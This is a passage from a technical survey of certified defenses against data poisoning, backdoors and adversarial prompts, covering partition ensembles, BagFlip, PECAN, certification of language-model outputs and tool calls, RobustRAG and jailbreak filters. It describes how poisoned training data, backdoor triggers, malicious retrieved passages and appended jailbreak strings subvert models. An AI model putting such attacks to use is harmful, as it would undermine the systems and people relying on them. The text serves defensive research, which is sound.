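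Two separate certificates are enough in the special case where the defender has an input x that nobody has altered, such as the defender's own photograph of a stop sign. Suppose the defender has trained a model on a dataset D′ that may contain poison. A poisoning certificate shows that training on the clean data D would have given the same answer for x. An evasion certificate for the trained model shows that no small trigger added to x changes that answer. Together they show that A(D, x) = A(D′, x) = A(D′, x′), where x′ is x with any such trigger added.

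For live inputs, the defender has only x′. Certificates computed at x′ show that A(D′, x′) equals both A(D, x′) and A(D′, x), but they do not show that it equals A(D, x), the answer an unpoisoned system would have given to the unaltered input.

### Poisoning that shrinks certified radii

Poisoning can also weaken the evasion certificates a defender can compute. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) altered the training images of one class so that smoothed classifiers would have small certified radii for that class.

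The CIFAR-10 attack targeted ships. It changed each training image of a ship by at most 0.03 per pixel value, about 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and left the labels correct. Choosing the changes meant solving two nested problems. The inner one trains a classifier on the poisoned images, and the outer one adjusts those images to reduce the average certified radius on clean ships. The researchers then trained new networks from scratch on the poisoned data and certified 500 clean test images, counting a misclassified image as a radius of zero.

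The table gives the results for ships with σ = 0.25. The last two columns show the share of ships that the smoothed classifier labeled correctly with a radius above zero.

| How the defender trained | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Correct, clean data | Correct, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With noisy images | 0.52 | 0.06 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER, which rewards large radii | 0.59 | 0.38 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
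| SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial examples | 0.50 | 0.27 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

Across 15 combinations of dataset, noise level and training method, the average radius fell by 25% to 89%. Poisoned data made for one training method also worked against the other two, and against deeper networks.

Ordinary poison, designed to reduce the accuracy of standard training, did much less damage when the defender trained with noisy images. It cut accuracy on ships from 92.7% to 0.4% with standard training, but only from 88.8% to 88.4% with the noisy images. Testing a smoothed classifier only against older poisoning attacks would therefore have made it look safe.

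Mehra and colleagues explain the effect with a one-dimensional linear classifier, whose certified radius is the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Suppose the training points of two classes average 0.2 and 0.8. A least-squares fit puts the boundary halfway between them, at 0.5. If the attacker moves every point of the first class down by 0.1, that class averages 0.1 and the boundary moves to 0.45. Clean test inputs of the first class have not moved, so the certified radius of each one still classified correctly shrinks by 0.05.

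The certificates computed for the poisoned models are still valid, but they are smaller because the models are less robust. The adversarial examples found against the CIFAR-10 model trained with noisy images required an average change with an L2 norm of 0.13, down from 1.75. A defender with clean test images would notice that the model now misclassified most ships, but a defender whose test images came from the same tampered source might not.

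This attack needs a large budget. The attacker altered all 5,000 ship images in CIFAR-10's training set, which is a tenth of the set and far more than any partition certificate for that dataset covers. In the linear model, altering half of those images by twice as much would have the same effect.

A backdoor can also target certification. In an MNIST experiment in *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021), a backdoor reduced both accuracy and certified robustness on images with the trigger. Removing the 75% of neurons with the lowest average activation, a known remedy for backdoors, restored accuracy on those images to only 63.6% and certified robustness to only 38.0%, compared with targets of 97.8% and 90.8% on clean images. If a system abstains whenever it has no certificate, an attacker can make it abstain by causing certification to fail.

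### What a partition ensemble guarantees about a triggered input

Researchers disagree about whether partition ensembles protect against backdoors, but they are referring to different guarantees. Wang and Feizi write that the ensembles do protect against backdoors, as long as the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) states that partitioning cannot handle backdoors.

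When an input x′ with a trigger arrives, the defender counts the ensemble's votes on x′ and computes the usual certificate from the vote gap. As Liu and colleagues point out, the certified input in a backdoor attack is the triggered one. The certificate therefore proves:

**A(D′, x′) = A(D, x′)**

The ensemble gives the triggered input the same answer it would have given after training on clean data. That answer may differ from A(D, x), the clean-trained ensemble's answer on the original input. Votes counted on the original input can't rule out a difference, because they don't measure how the classifiers respond to the trigger.

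Whether the partition certificate is enough depends on the trigger. In the spam example, the trigger is an invented company name that doesn't appear in clean mail. Adding it to a spam message should have little effect on a filter trained on clean mail, so the message should still go to the junk folder, and the certificate is enough. But a trigger made of ordinary business vocabulary may get the message past a clean filter too, in which case the certificate is valid but guarantees the wrong classification.

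An experiment in malware detection shows how often this can happen. In *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) poisoned 600 of the 600,000 training programs in EMBER, a malware dataset, with a backdoor whose trigger changes three features of a program. A partition ensemble of 3,000 classifiers labeled 33.9% of the triggered malware as harmless, with certificates large enough to cover all 600 poisoned programs.

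The poison can't have caused those answers. It amounts to a symmetric difference of 1,200, so with two labels a certificate of that size requires at least 2,700 of the 3,000 votes. The poisoned programs are in at most 600 parts, so at least 2,100 of the classifiers that voted to let the malware through had trained on no poisoned program. Either the trigger alone changed their votes, or they would have missed the malware without it.

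### RAB: noise in every training image

To guarantee A(D′, x′) = A(D, x), a method has to limit the effects of both the trigger and the poison. One approach is to randomize both the training data and the input. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) proved a general theorem for this approach. They treat the training set and the test input as one long list of numbers, add noise to the whole list, and apply the Neyman-Pearson argument to it.

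With Gaussian noise of the same σ everywhere, the theorem gives a radius for the combined change. Let δ₁ to δᵣ be the changes to r training images and δ the change to the input. If the winning label has a vote share of at least p, and all other labels together have at most 1 − p, the prediction is safe when:

**√(‖δ‖² + ‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < σΦ⁻¹(p)**

If σ = 1 (noise as large as the distance from black to white) and p = 0.99, the right side is 2.33 and its square is 5.4. If the trigger turns one black pixel white, each image that contains it adds 1 to the sum of squares. The certificate therefore covers at most five such images in total, for example four training images and the test input.

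Weber and colleagues' backdoor certificate is narrower than this. It adds up only the changes to the training images and compares two models on the same triggered input, so its guarantee has the same form as that of a partition ensemble. Both models are also trained with any labels the attacker changed. If the attacker adds a patch to 50 images and relabels them, the certificate compares the poisoned model with one trained on those images without the patch but still with the wrong labels.

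The defender trains many networks, each on a fresh noisy copy of the training set, and takes a vote of their predictions. Networks trained on noisy images do poorly on clean ones, so the method also adds noise to the test input. This noise is a fixed pattern for each network, generated from a hash of that network. For nearest-neighbor classifiers, Weber and colleagues can calculate the vote exactly, without sampling.

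### BagFlip: subsamples and random flips

RAB includes every poisoned image in every training run, so even slight changes to many images quickly add up to more than the certified radius. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2022) reduces this problem by combining noise with bagging, so that most base classifiers train on little or no poisoned data. It randomly changes some features in each subsample and in the test input, and can also flip training labels at random if the attacker may change them.

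The noise on the test input limits the effect of the trigger. Suppose pixels are either black or white, the noise flips each with probability 20%, and A has 95% of the votes on the original input. The attacker now changes one pixel. Noisy copies with the new value at that pixel made up 20% of the total before the change and 80% after it, so they become four times as common. In the worst case, the 5% of votes against A all came from those copies. The votes against A then grow to 20%, so A keeps at least 80%.

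Poisoned training images increase this factor. If the attacker changed one pixel in each of them, votes against A can become up to 4 × 4 = 16 times as common in subsamples with one poisoned image, and up to 64 times as common in those with two. Subsamples with several poisoned images are rare, however. With 100 images per subsample and a vote share of 95%, adding up all the cases shows that A keeps its majority if the attacker altered fewer than about 0.9% of the training images (roughly 540 of 60,000), even with the trigger also present in the test input.

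The calculation is hard because there are so many possible noisy subsamples. Zhang and colleagues group them by how many poisoned examples they contain and by how closely they match the clean and the poisoned data. Ignoring the very unlikely groups cut the time to prepare a table of certificates for MNIST from 85 hours to 2 hours.

Two tests compared BagFlip with RAB on datasets containing a backdoor with a one-pixel trigger. The percentages of poisoned examples are the amounts of poisoning that the certificates had to cover.

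| Task | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy, no poisoned examples | Certified accuracy with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 0 and 1 | RAB | 100.0% | 74.4% | 0% at 1.5% |
| MNIST digits 0 and 1 | BagFlip | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.8% at 1.5% |
| Two classes of CIFAR-10 | RAB | 73.3% | 0% | 0% at 0.1% |
| Two classes of CIFAR-10 | BagFlip | 71.7% | 41.0% | 34.6% at 0.1% |

These tasks have two labels. BagFlip certified almost nothing against backdoors on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 or on EMBER. Classifying either dataset requires more detail than classifying MNIST, and classifiers trained on heavily randomized data lose too much accuracy. BagFlip's threat model also covers only alterations to existing examples, not the insertion of new ones.

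### PECAN: an evasion certificate for each member

PECAN, which the same team published a year later, needs no noise. It trains a partition ensemble and then computes an evasion certificate for each member at the test input, usually by bound propagation. Poisoning can invalidate an evasion certificate by changing the model it was computed for, but each poisoned example can change only one member of the ensemble, so the certificates for all the other members remain valid.

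After an attack, each member belongs to at least one of these groups:

- **Uncertified members.** The trigger may change their votes, so the certifier assumes that the attacker controls them all.
- **Members with poisoned data.** Their models may have changed, so their evasion certificates no longer count. There is at most one for each insertion or deletion.
- **Certified members with unchanged data.** These vote as before, whatever trigger the attacker adds within the evasion budget.

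Let c_A be the number of certified votes for the winner A, c_B the number for a rival B, and u the number of uncertified members. As before, t_B is 1 if B would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The certificate is:

**ρ = ⌊(c_A − u − max(c_B + t_B)) / 2⌋**

Suppose 1,000 members vote as follows, and A wins ties:

| Label | All votes | Certified votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 640 |
| B | 160 | 60 |
| C | 140 | 120 |

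There are 180 uncertified members, including 60 that voted for A. The certifier assumes that the trigger moves all 180 votes to the rival that benefits most, C, which would then have 120 + 180 = 300 votes against 640 for A. Poisoning can close this gap of 340 to a tie by changing 170 more votes, so the certificate is 170 insertions or deletions. The ordinary partition certificate for the same vote is (700 − 160)/2 = 270, but it doesn't account for the trigger.

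The choice of rival matters when there are three or more labels. Zhang and colleagues use the runner-up in the ordinary vote, here B. This gives (640 − 60 − 180)/2 = 200, which is too large because 190 poisoned examples could reduce A to 450 votes and raise C to 490. An implementation of PECAN should therefore check every rival label and keep the smallest result.

The EMBER experiment compared PECAN with each of its two components used alone. The evasion-only defense was a single network, trained on the poisoned data and certified by bound propagation.

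| Defense | Triggered malware passed as harmless | Triggered malware caught | Abstained | Correct on the clean test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% |
| Partition ensemble | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| Evasion certificate only | 6.6% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% |

PECAN let through the least malware, but largely because it abstained so often. On the clean test set, it abstained on 56.4% of programs, while the undefended network classified nearly all of the set correctly. A security team would need another way to handle more than half of its files. The 2.2% that PECAN still got wrong does not contradict its certificates, which guarantee that an answer is stable but not that it is correct.

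On MNIST with a one-pixel trigger, PECAN with 3,000 members had higher certified accuracy than BagFlip when the attacker altered up to 0.63% of the training set. Between 0.98% and 1.63%, BagFlip still certified some images but PECAN certified none. PECAN also covers insertions and deletions, so it counts each alteration as two changes.

As with other partition ensembles, PECAN's certificate cannot exceed half the number of parts. Evasion certificates are also slow to compute for larger networks. Certifying one small ImageNet-style photograph for 100 networks with a more precise verifier took 42 minutes. PECAN can use better evasion certifiers without changing the proof. It can also use improved voting schemes such as Finite Aggregation, once the vote count accounts for uncertified members.

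### FullCert: ranges for both weights and inputs

FullCert certifies a single network. For each parameter, it computes a range of values that poisoned training could produce, then passes a range of inputs through the network. Each layer therefore multiplies ranges of weights by ranges of inputs. In the single-weight model at the start of this section, w lies between 0.85 and 1.15 and x between 0.45 and 0.55, so their product lies between 0.3825 and 0.6325. The score can therefore be negative, and there is no certificate.

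When the calculation gives a certificate, it covers every combination of allowed changes to the training data and the input. The certificate holds with certainty and requires only one training run. The attacker may alter every feature of every training example, but only by a very small amount.

Lorenz and colleagues tested this on two tasks with two labels each, using the same budget for the training data and the input. Two-Moons consists of points in two interlocking crescents, and MNIST 1/7 contains only the digits 1 and 7.

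| Task | Training examples | Largest change to each value | Certified accuracy from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 1,000 | 0.001 | 75% |
| MNIST 1/7 | 9,831 | 0.0001 | 60% |

An untrained network starts at about 50% on either task, so the MNIST result is only ten points better than guessing. The budget of 0.0001 is also tiny, about a fortieth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who has to supply ordinary image files can't make a change that small, so the certificate covers no actual attack on such files. It could still matter for data with continuous values, such as sensor readings.

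Training from a better starting point raised certified accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues first trained networks on 100 examples that they assumed the attacker could not tamper with, then continued with the interval method on the rest. But the second stage added less as the starting accuracy rose, and it added nothing for the best starting points, where the certificate therefore depends almost entirely on the 100 trusted examples.

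For smaller networks on Two-Moons, average certified accuracy over ten runs fell from 82.2% at a budget of 0.001 to 71.5% at 0.01 and 36.7% at 0.1. At the largest budget, some runs failed to converge because the parameter ranges kept widening.

FullCert and BagFlip each work only under their own threat model. On Two-Moons, where the attacker may slightly move every point, FullCert certifies predictions. BagFlip does not, because every example may be poisoned and so no subsample is clean. On MNIST 1/7, where the attacker may change one pixel or label in a small share of the images, only BagFlip certifies predictions, because turning one pixel from black to white exceeds FullCert's budget by a factor of 10,000. BagFlip trains 1,000 networks, and its certificates have a small chance of being false.

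A certifier can also pass a range of inputs through the parameter ranges that *Abstract Gradient Training* computes. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* suggests combining such bounds with partitioning, which EnsembleCert now does, but only for poisoned data. Adding an evasion certificate for each ensemble member, as PECAN does, would extend EnsembleCert to triggers.

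### Dividing features or links

Every member of a partition ensemble receives the whole input, including any trigger, so Hammoudeh and Lowd proposed dividing the features instead of the training examples. Each classifier uses only its own group of features in training and prediction. If a trigger always occupies the same three features, it can affect at most three classifiers, however many training examples contain it.

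Zhang and colleagues tested this method on the EMBER backdoor with eight classifiers. If all eight agree, their answer keeps a five-to-three majority even after an attacker changes three votes. In the test, 0.7% of the triggered malware evaded detection, and the method correctly classified 76.4% of the clean test set, compared with 42.4% for PECAN.

Dividing the features works poorly when the trigger is large or can appear in different places. With three different triggers of three features each, the ensemble needed 23 classifiers and caught 13.1% of the triggered malware, compared with 36.7% for PECAN. Against an 8 × 8 patch on CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble needed 256 classifiers with four pixels each and abstained on every image. Dividing the features also does not cover an attacker who changes labels or inserts examples.

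The same idea suits graphs, where one change can be poisoning and evasion at once. In a citation network, a graph neural network labels each paper using the papers linked to it. Training often uses the whole citation network, including papers whose labels the model will later predict. An attacker who adds a false citation to one of those papers before training changes both the training data and the model's input for that paper. Adding it after training changes only the input.

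A defender can cover both cases by using a hash to assign each link to one part and having each classifier use only the links in its own part during training and prediction. A false link then affects at most one vote, whether the attacker adds it before or after training. If class A leads by 40 votes and wins ties, the prediction is safe against 20 added or deleted links in either setting.

Accuracy drops because each classifier has few links to use, as *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* showed. The guarantee also covers only links. If every classifier uses the full text of every paper, an attacker who edits one paper's text can affect all of them.

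## Certifying language models

A partition ensemble certifies one answer from a short list of labels, but a language model writes a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 50,000. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapt partition ensembles to token sequences and explain why the ordinary certificate does not apply to them.

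Each token depends on the tokens before it. Suppose an ensemble generates "Add 2.3 g of copper sulfate". The certificate for the "3" counts the members' votes when "Add 2." is the preceding text. If poisoned data changes "Add" to "Pipette", the preceding text is different and the members may vote differently, so the certificate for the "3" no longer holds.

Voting on whole responses would avoid this, but a 100-token response has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions. The members would rarely produce the same one, so no version would win by much.

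Many changes are also harmless, such as beginning a set of cleaning instructions with "To" instead of "You". An ordinary certificate treats that change the same as one that adds advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two guarantees. An output is stable if no attack within the budget can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no attack within the budget can turn it into any output on a list of harmful outputs. Stability suits a chemical dose, where any change matters, while validity is enough for advice that a model can word safely in many ways.

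A validity certificate covers only the exact wordings on its list of harmful outputs. Ruling out "mix bleach with ammonia" does not rule out "combine ammonia and bleach". The definition also assumes the harmful text starts directly after the prompt, so it does not cover harmful text that follows an innocent sentence. Validity works best where the harmful outputs are easy to list, as with an agent that must choose one of 150 tools.

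### Moving votes to a target token

Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes an attacker must change to make a particular token win. It makes the usual assumption that one inserted or deleted training example gives the attacker full control of one member's vote.

Suppose 20 members vote on the first token of a reply to a dangerous request, and the attacker wants "Sure" to win. To succeed with the fewest changed votes, the attacker always moves votes from the leading token to "Sure". Once two other tokens tie for the lead, the attacker has to take votes from both.

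| Votes moved | "Sorry" | "I" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

If "Sure" loses ties, the attack must change six votes. Comparing "Sure" only with "Sorry" would give five, because that ignores the votes for "I". The first token's stability is much less robust than its validity, since changing two votes is enough to make "I" the winner.

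In general, let v_t be the target's votes and v_c those of another token c. If the target loses ties, the attacker needs the smallest r for which:

**sum over all other tokens c of max(0, v_c − v_t − r + 1) ≤ r**

The left side is the number of votes the attacker must take from the other tokens for the target, which now has v_t + r votes, to beat them all. Ghitu and Wicker call r the radius. It is the size of the smallest attack that might succeed, so a radius of 6 certifies the output against five insertions or deletions.

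### From one token to a conversation

To certify the stability of a longer text, the ensemble votes on one token at a time, and each winning token is added to every member's input before the next vote. The radius of the text is the smallest radius among its tokens, so a text whose three tokens have radii of 40, 12 and 60 has a radius of 12. An attacker with 12 changes might alter the second token, and the third token's radius of 60 would then no longer apply.

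Ghitu and Wicker also take the smallest radius for validity, which is cautious. The largest radius would also be a valid limit, because an attacker who wants a whole harmful phrase has to force every token in it.

Token-by-token voting is slow because all members must finish one token before any can start the next. In the phrase-level version, each member writes several tokens on its own and the ensemble votes on the whole phrase. The vote calculation is otherwise the same. With five-token phrases, checking a harmful text takes about a fifth of the work. Longer phrases split the vote among slightly different wordings, which shrinks the radius. In tests on two models, however, later phrases were often more robust than earlier ones, because the members tended to give the same standard refusal.

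The multi-turn version uses the fact that an attacker may have to succeed several times. If the user asks "Are you sure?" after harmful advice, the poisoned model must confirm the advice for the attack to succeed. Ghitu and Wicker use an integer program to calculate the most damage one attack can do across many prompts, as in the collective certificates for bagging.

The printed version of this program has two slips that need correcting before it is implemented. The program maximizes the share of prompts that the attacker changes, but in the accompanying theorem the result is the share that stay safe. The program also lets the attacker use only members that already vote for the harmful token, although those members are useless to the attacker, as is correctly assumed in the proof.

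### Certifying tool calls

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's choice of tool, such as a program that transfers money. They divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 each. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, on each part using LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights. Every valid call other than the ensemble's own choice counted as harmful, so validity here was nearly the same as ordinary stability.

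| | Original model | Additions to all layers | Additions to the last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool chosen | 40% | 67% | 54% |
| Median radius | – | 249 | 163 |
| Time per answer on one GPU | 0.3 seconds | 150 seconds | about 25 seconds |

The median radius of 249 is close to the maximum of 250 for 500 members, so nearly all of them agreed on at least half the requests. The median also counts requests where they chose the wrong tool, so the share with both the right tool and a radius of at least 249 could be as low as 17%.

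Ghitu and Wicker describe the result as protection against an adversary who modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset, but their budget is a symmetric difference, which counts each altered example as one deletion and one insertion. A radius of 249 therefore covers 248 insertions or deletions but only 124 altered examples, or about 0.25% of the dataset.

Training and deploying all 500 models took less than two hours in total on one GPU, but each answer is slow because every model has to run. Running the models in parallel could bring the time back to 0.3 seconds, but only with far more hardware. Training just the last three layers reduces the computation per answer, because all the models share the first 13. It also lowers accuracy and shrinks the radii.

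### Preference training with 20 parts

Ghitu and Wicker also certified models trained on human preferences. The Anthropic data consists of pairs of responses, one more helpful and the other more harmless. They split the data into 20 parts and trained each ensemble member for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for a single model. For validity, they used the helpful but potentially unsafe responses as the harmful texts. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the first token was certified.

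| Model | Stable at 5 changes | Valid at 5 changes | Stable at 9 changes | Valid at 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70.2% | 99.1% | 45.5% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.2% | 98.5% | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67.4% | 95.6% | 22.5% | 38.6% |

Stability declined quickly after the first token. On average, about six tokens were stable with a budget of one change, and less than one was stable with a budget of nine. Adding a run-off between the two leading tokens raised first-token stability at nine changes to between 42% and 62%. Validity lasted longer, for 20 to 25 tokens at one change and eight or nine tokens at nine changes.

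For batches of 100 separate prompts, the collective program raised first-token validity at nine changes to between 92.6% and 99.0%. A similar program raised stability by at most about nine percentage points. The printed version contains errors, so a defender should recompute the validity figures before relying on them.

The members also chose their tokens with some randomness, so the deployed system has to keep their random seeds fixed.

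With 20 parts, no certificate can cover more than about ten changes, far fewer than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. But in practice the ensembles resisted much larger attacks. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen topic after the phrase "What do you think?", the attack succeeded less often against the ensemble than against a single model in all 24 comparisons. Where the single model was most vulnerable, the success rate was 48.9%, compared with 5.7% for the ensemble.

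These certificates, like those for ensembles built on CLIP, assume that the shared pretrained model is clean, since every ensemble member could inherit a backdoor from it. Ghitu and Wicker also exclude prompt triggers and other attacks at prediction time.

### Attacks on examples in the prompt

Some of the text that a language model reads at prediction time resembles training data, such as a few labeled examples from a user or ten web pages from a search engine. Tampering with this text is an evasion attack because it does not change the model's weights. S(x) contains every input that differs from x in up to a given number of examples or pages. As in poisoning, the attacker's budget limits how many items can be changed but not what the attacker writes in them. Defenders can therefore use the proofs developed for poisoning, without training hundreds of models.

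*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) certifies classifiers that learn from a few examples per class. A pretrained model turns each example and the test input into a list of numbers, and FCert measures the distance from the test input's list to each example's. For each class, it discards the largest and smallest distances and averages the rest, then predicts the class with the smallest average.

Suppose a help desk has five example messages for each of two classes, and a new message lies at distances 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 from the "billing" examples and 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 from the "technical" ones. FCert drops the two largest and two smallest distances in each class, leaving the medians, 4 and 9, as the scores. An attacker can raise the billing score most by replacing the closest billing examples with very distant ones, and can lower the technical score most by replacing the most distant technical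 examples with very close ones.

| Poisoned examples in each class | Highest billing score | Lowest technical score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |

The answer is therefore safe against two poisoned examples in each class. An attacker who poisons three of the five examples in a class can move the median anywhere.

The method needs only the numbers the pretrained model outputs, so it works through commercial interfaces. On posts from 20 newsgroups, using models from Google and OpenAI, it certified more than bagging, partitioning or nearest neighbors. It assumes that the pretrained model is clean and the test input unaltered.

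In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (October 2025), Lai, Xue and colleagues added class names as a source of information, using models trained to match images or graph nodes with text. Their method, LeFCert, also measures the test input's distance from a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", which an attacker who controls only the examples cannot change. Each class's score combines this distance with trimmed averages of the distances to the examples.

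With five classes, ten examples each and three poisoned examples in total, LeFCert's certified accuracy was 96% on small photographs, 92% on larger ones and 84% on birds. FCert reached 72%, 70% and 66%. Each figure comes from only 50 test images, and none of the experiments involved generating text. Lai and colleagues also didn't report an important baseline, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the class names and so can't be affected by poisoned examples. Without it, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from learning safely and how much from relying less on the examples.

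Neither method certified anything in these tests once five of the ten examples in a class could be poisoned. Lai and colleagues obtained certificates against more poisoned examples by assuming that the attacker can change each poisoned image by an L2 distance of at most 0.1. A version that adds noise to the images and then removes it with a diffusion model certified 48% of the larger photographs against seven poisoned examples. It took about an hour for 50 test images, while the basic method took five seconds.

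### Attacks on retrieved documents

Many systems search for relevant passages and give them to the language model along with the question. A single malicious passage can then determine the answer, through either a false claim or instructions that the model follows. RobustRAG, introduced by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers.

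For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote across the retrieved passages. Suppose it uses ten passages and an attacker can insert one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked passage. The certifier counts the votes from the nine original passages that remain. If they split six to three, the inserted passage can raise the runner-up only to four votes, so the answer is safe. In general, the winning answer's lead among the remaining passages must be larger than the number of inserted passages.

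Free-text answers have to be combined differently, since "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough of the answers. It then asks the model to answer the question using these keywords, without the passages.

Suppose a keyword is kept only if it appears in at least two of ten answers, one of which comes from a malicious passage. If "Everest" appears in seven of the nine clean answers, it is always kept. If "Nepal" appears in one, the attacker can decide whether it is kept by adding a second mention. If "Fuji" appears in none, the malicious passage cannot get it onto the list alone. The certifier runs the model on both possible keyword lists and takes the worse answer. If more than 15 keywords are undecided, the certifier gives no certificate because it would have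 too many lists to try.

A second method adds up the next-token probabilities that the model produces from each passage. One passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so an attacker who controls a limited number of passages cannot overturn a large enough lead. This method suits longer texts, for which keywords lose too much information.

| Task, with the model Mistral-7B | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy, one malicious passage in ten |
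|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about current events | 81% | 71% |
| Short answers about current events, by keywords | 71% | 38% |
| Short answers to search queries, by keywords | 61% | 26% |

Each figure comes from 100 questions. An ordinary system scored 69% on the short-answer questions about current events but had no certified accuracy. Known attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against ordinary systems and at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as an ordinary system.

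Xiang and colleagues compute their certificates from clean passages and known correct answers, so the certificates measure the system's robustness on a test set and do not show whether a particular live answer is safe. The approach needs several good passages that each contain the answer, and it works poorly on questions that require combining facts from different passages. Its certified accuracy falls to zero when five of the ten passages are malicious.

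### Erasing parts of a prompt

A user can also attack the prompt directly. Models trained to refuse harmful requests often comply when the user appends a string of apparently meaningless tokens. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) certify a filter that should catch such requests.

Their procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions it checks is the original request, so erase-and-check rejects the prompt whenever the filter flags the original.

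Tokens added elsewhere require more checks. The procedure has to try erasing each possible block of tokens if the attacker inserts a single block, and each possible combination if the added tokens may be scattered. A prompt of 20 tokens has 60,459 shortened versions with one to six tokens missing, and a prompt of 40 tokens has about 4.6 million. In tests with a small filter, erasing up to 30 tokens in one block took 0.3 seconds, while erasing up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

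The certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests, which was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2 and 100% for a small classifier called DistilBERT. This rate does not depend on d, but a larger d means checking more versions of each prompt, which takes longer and makes false alarms more likely. A harmless prompt can be rejected because one of its versions is harmful. For example, removing "never" from "never mix bleach with ammonia" leaves dangerous advice. For suffixes, the procedure still accepted at least 97% of safe prompts with either filter.

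The guarantee holds only if the filter recognizes the original request. DistilBERT scored 100% on 120 requests from the same collection as its training examples, so it may do worse on others. The certificate covers only added tokens, so it does not apply if an attacker rewords the request.

### Smoothing over text

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, a defense that makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes characters in each, and combines the model's responses. SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed in the string the attacker added to the prompt. Under that assumption, a standard counting argument gives the probability that the attack fails on most copies.

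Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models and found that it fails. As more characters changed, the success rate of attacks fell gradually and did not drop to zero. In one fitted curve for Llama 2, attacks still succeeded about 10% of the time after ten changes, and the rate leveled off at about 4%.

A weaker assumption is that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k changes, where ε is estimated from known attacks. For one type of attack on Llama 2, k = 6, ε = 5% and ten copies give an estimated chance of at least 95% of stopping it. This is a useful prediction for familiar attacks, but a string designed to survive random changes can have a much higher ε.

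Later work avoids assumptions about the attack by hiding tokens, as randomized ablation hides pixels. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave the system's instructions intact and show the model only k randomly chosen tokens of the N tokens in the user's input. They train the model to judge such fragments and take a majority vote across them on whether to refuse. In their tests, the success rate of a strong attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

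Their printed certificate is wrong, however. Let P be the probability that a random selection avoids all R changed tokens, and p_A and p_B the vote shares of the two answers. The paper accepts a certificate when p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P. As with hidden pixels, the attack can reduce the gap by up to 2(1 − P), so the correct condition is:

**p_A − p_B > 2 − 2P**

Suppose each copy of the prompt keeps half the tokens, and the model refuses 60% of the copies, including every copy that contains the word "bomb". Half the copies contain that word, so an attacker who misspells it could reduce the refusals to 10%, yet the printed condition certifies the prompt against one changed token. For a 100-token prompt with ten tokens kept in each copy and a vote share of 95%, the printed condition certifies the prompt against 24 changed tokens, while the correct condition certifies it against five.

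Even the corrected certificate covers only replaced tokens, because the distance compares the two prompts position by position. Attackers usually append strings to a request, which makes it longer, so the guarantee doesn't cover these attacks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a general analysis of smoothing defenses for language models and a defense that also works with closed models because it needs only a model's outputs.

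## Checking a robustness certificate before relying on it

A certificate with a correct proof can still fail to protect a deployed system. The proof may cover a different attack from the one the system faces, assume that some of the data is clean, or describe an algorithm that differs from the code. An auditor can check for these problems in the following order.

| | Check | Error it catches | How the error shows |
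|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down every change the attacker could make | The certificate covers a different attack | A realistic change has no place in the budget |
| 2 | List every component that all predictions share, and the data behind it | Hidden trust in pretrained features or unlabeled data | The budget does not count changes to that data |
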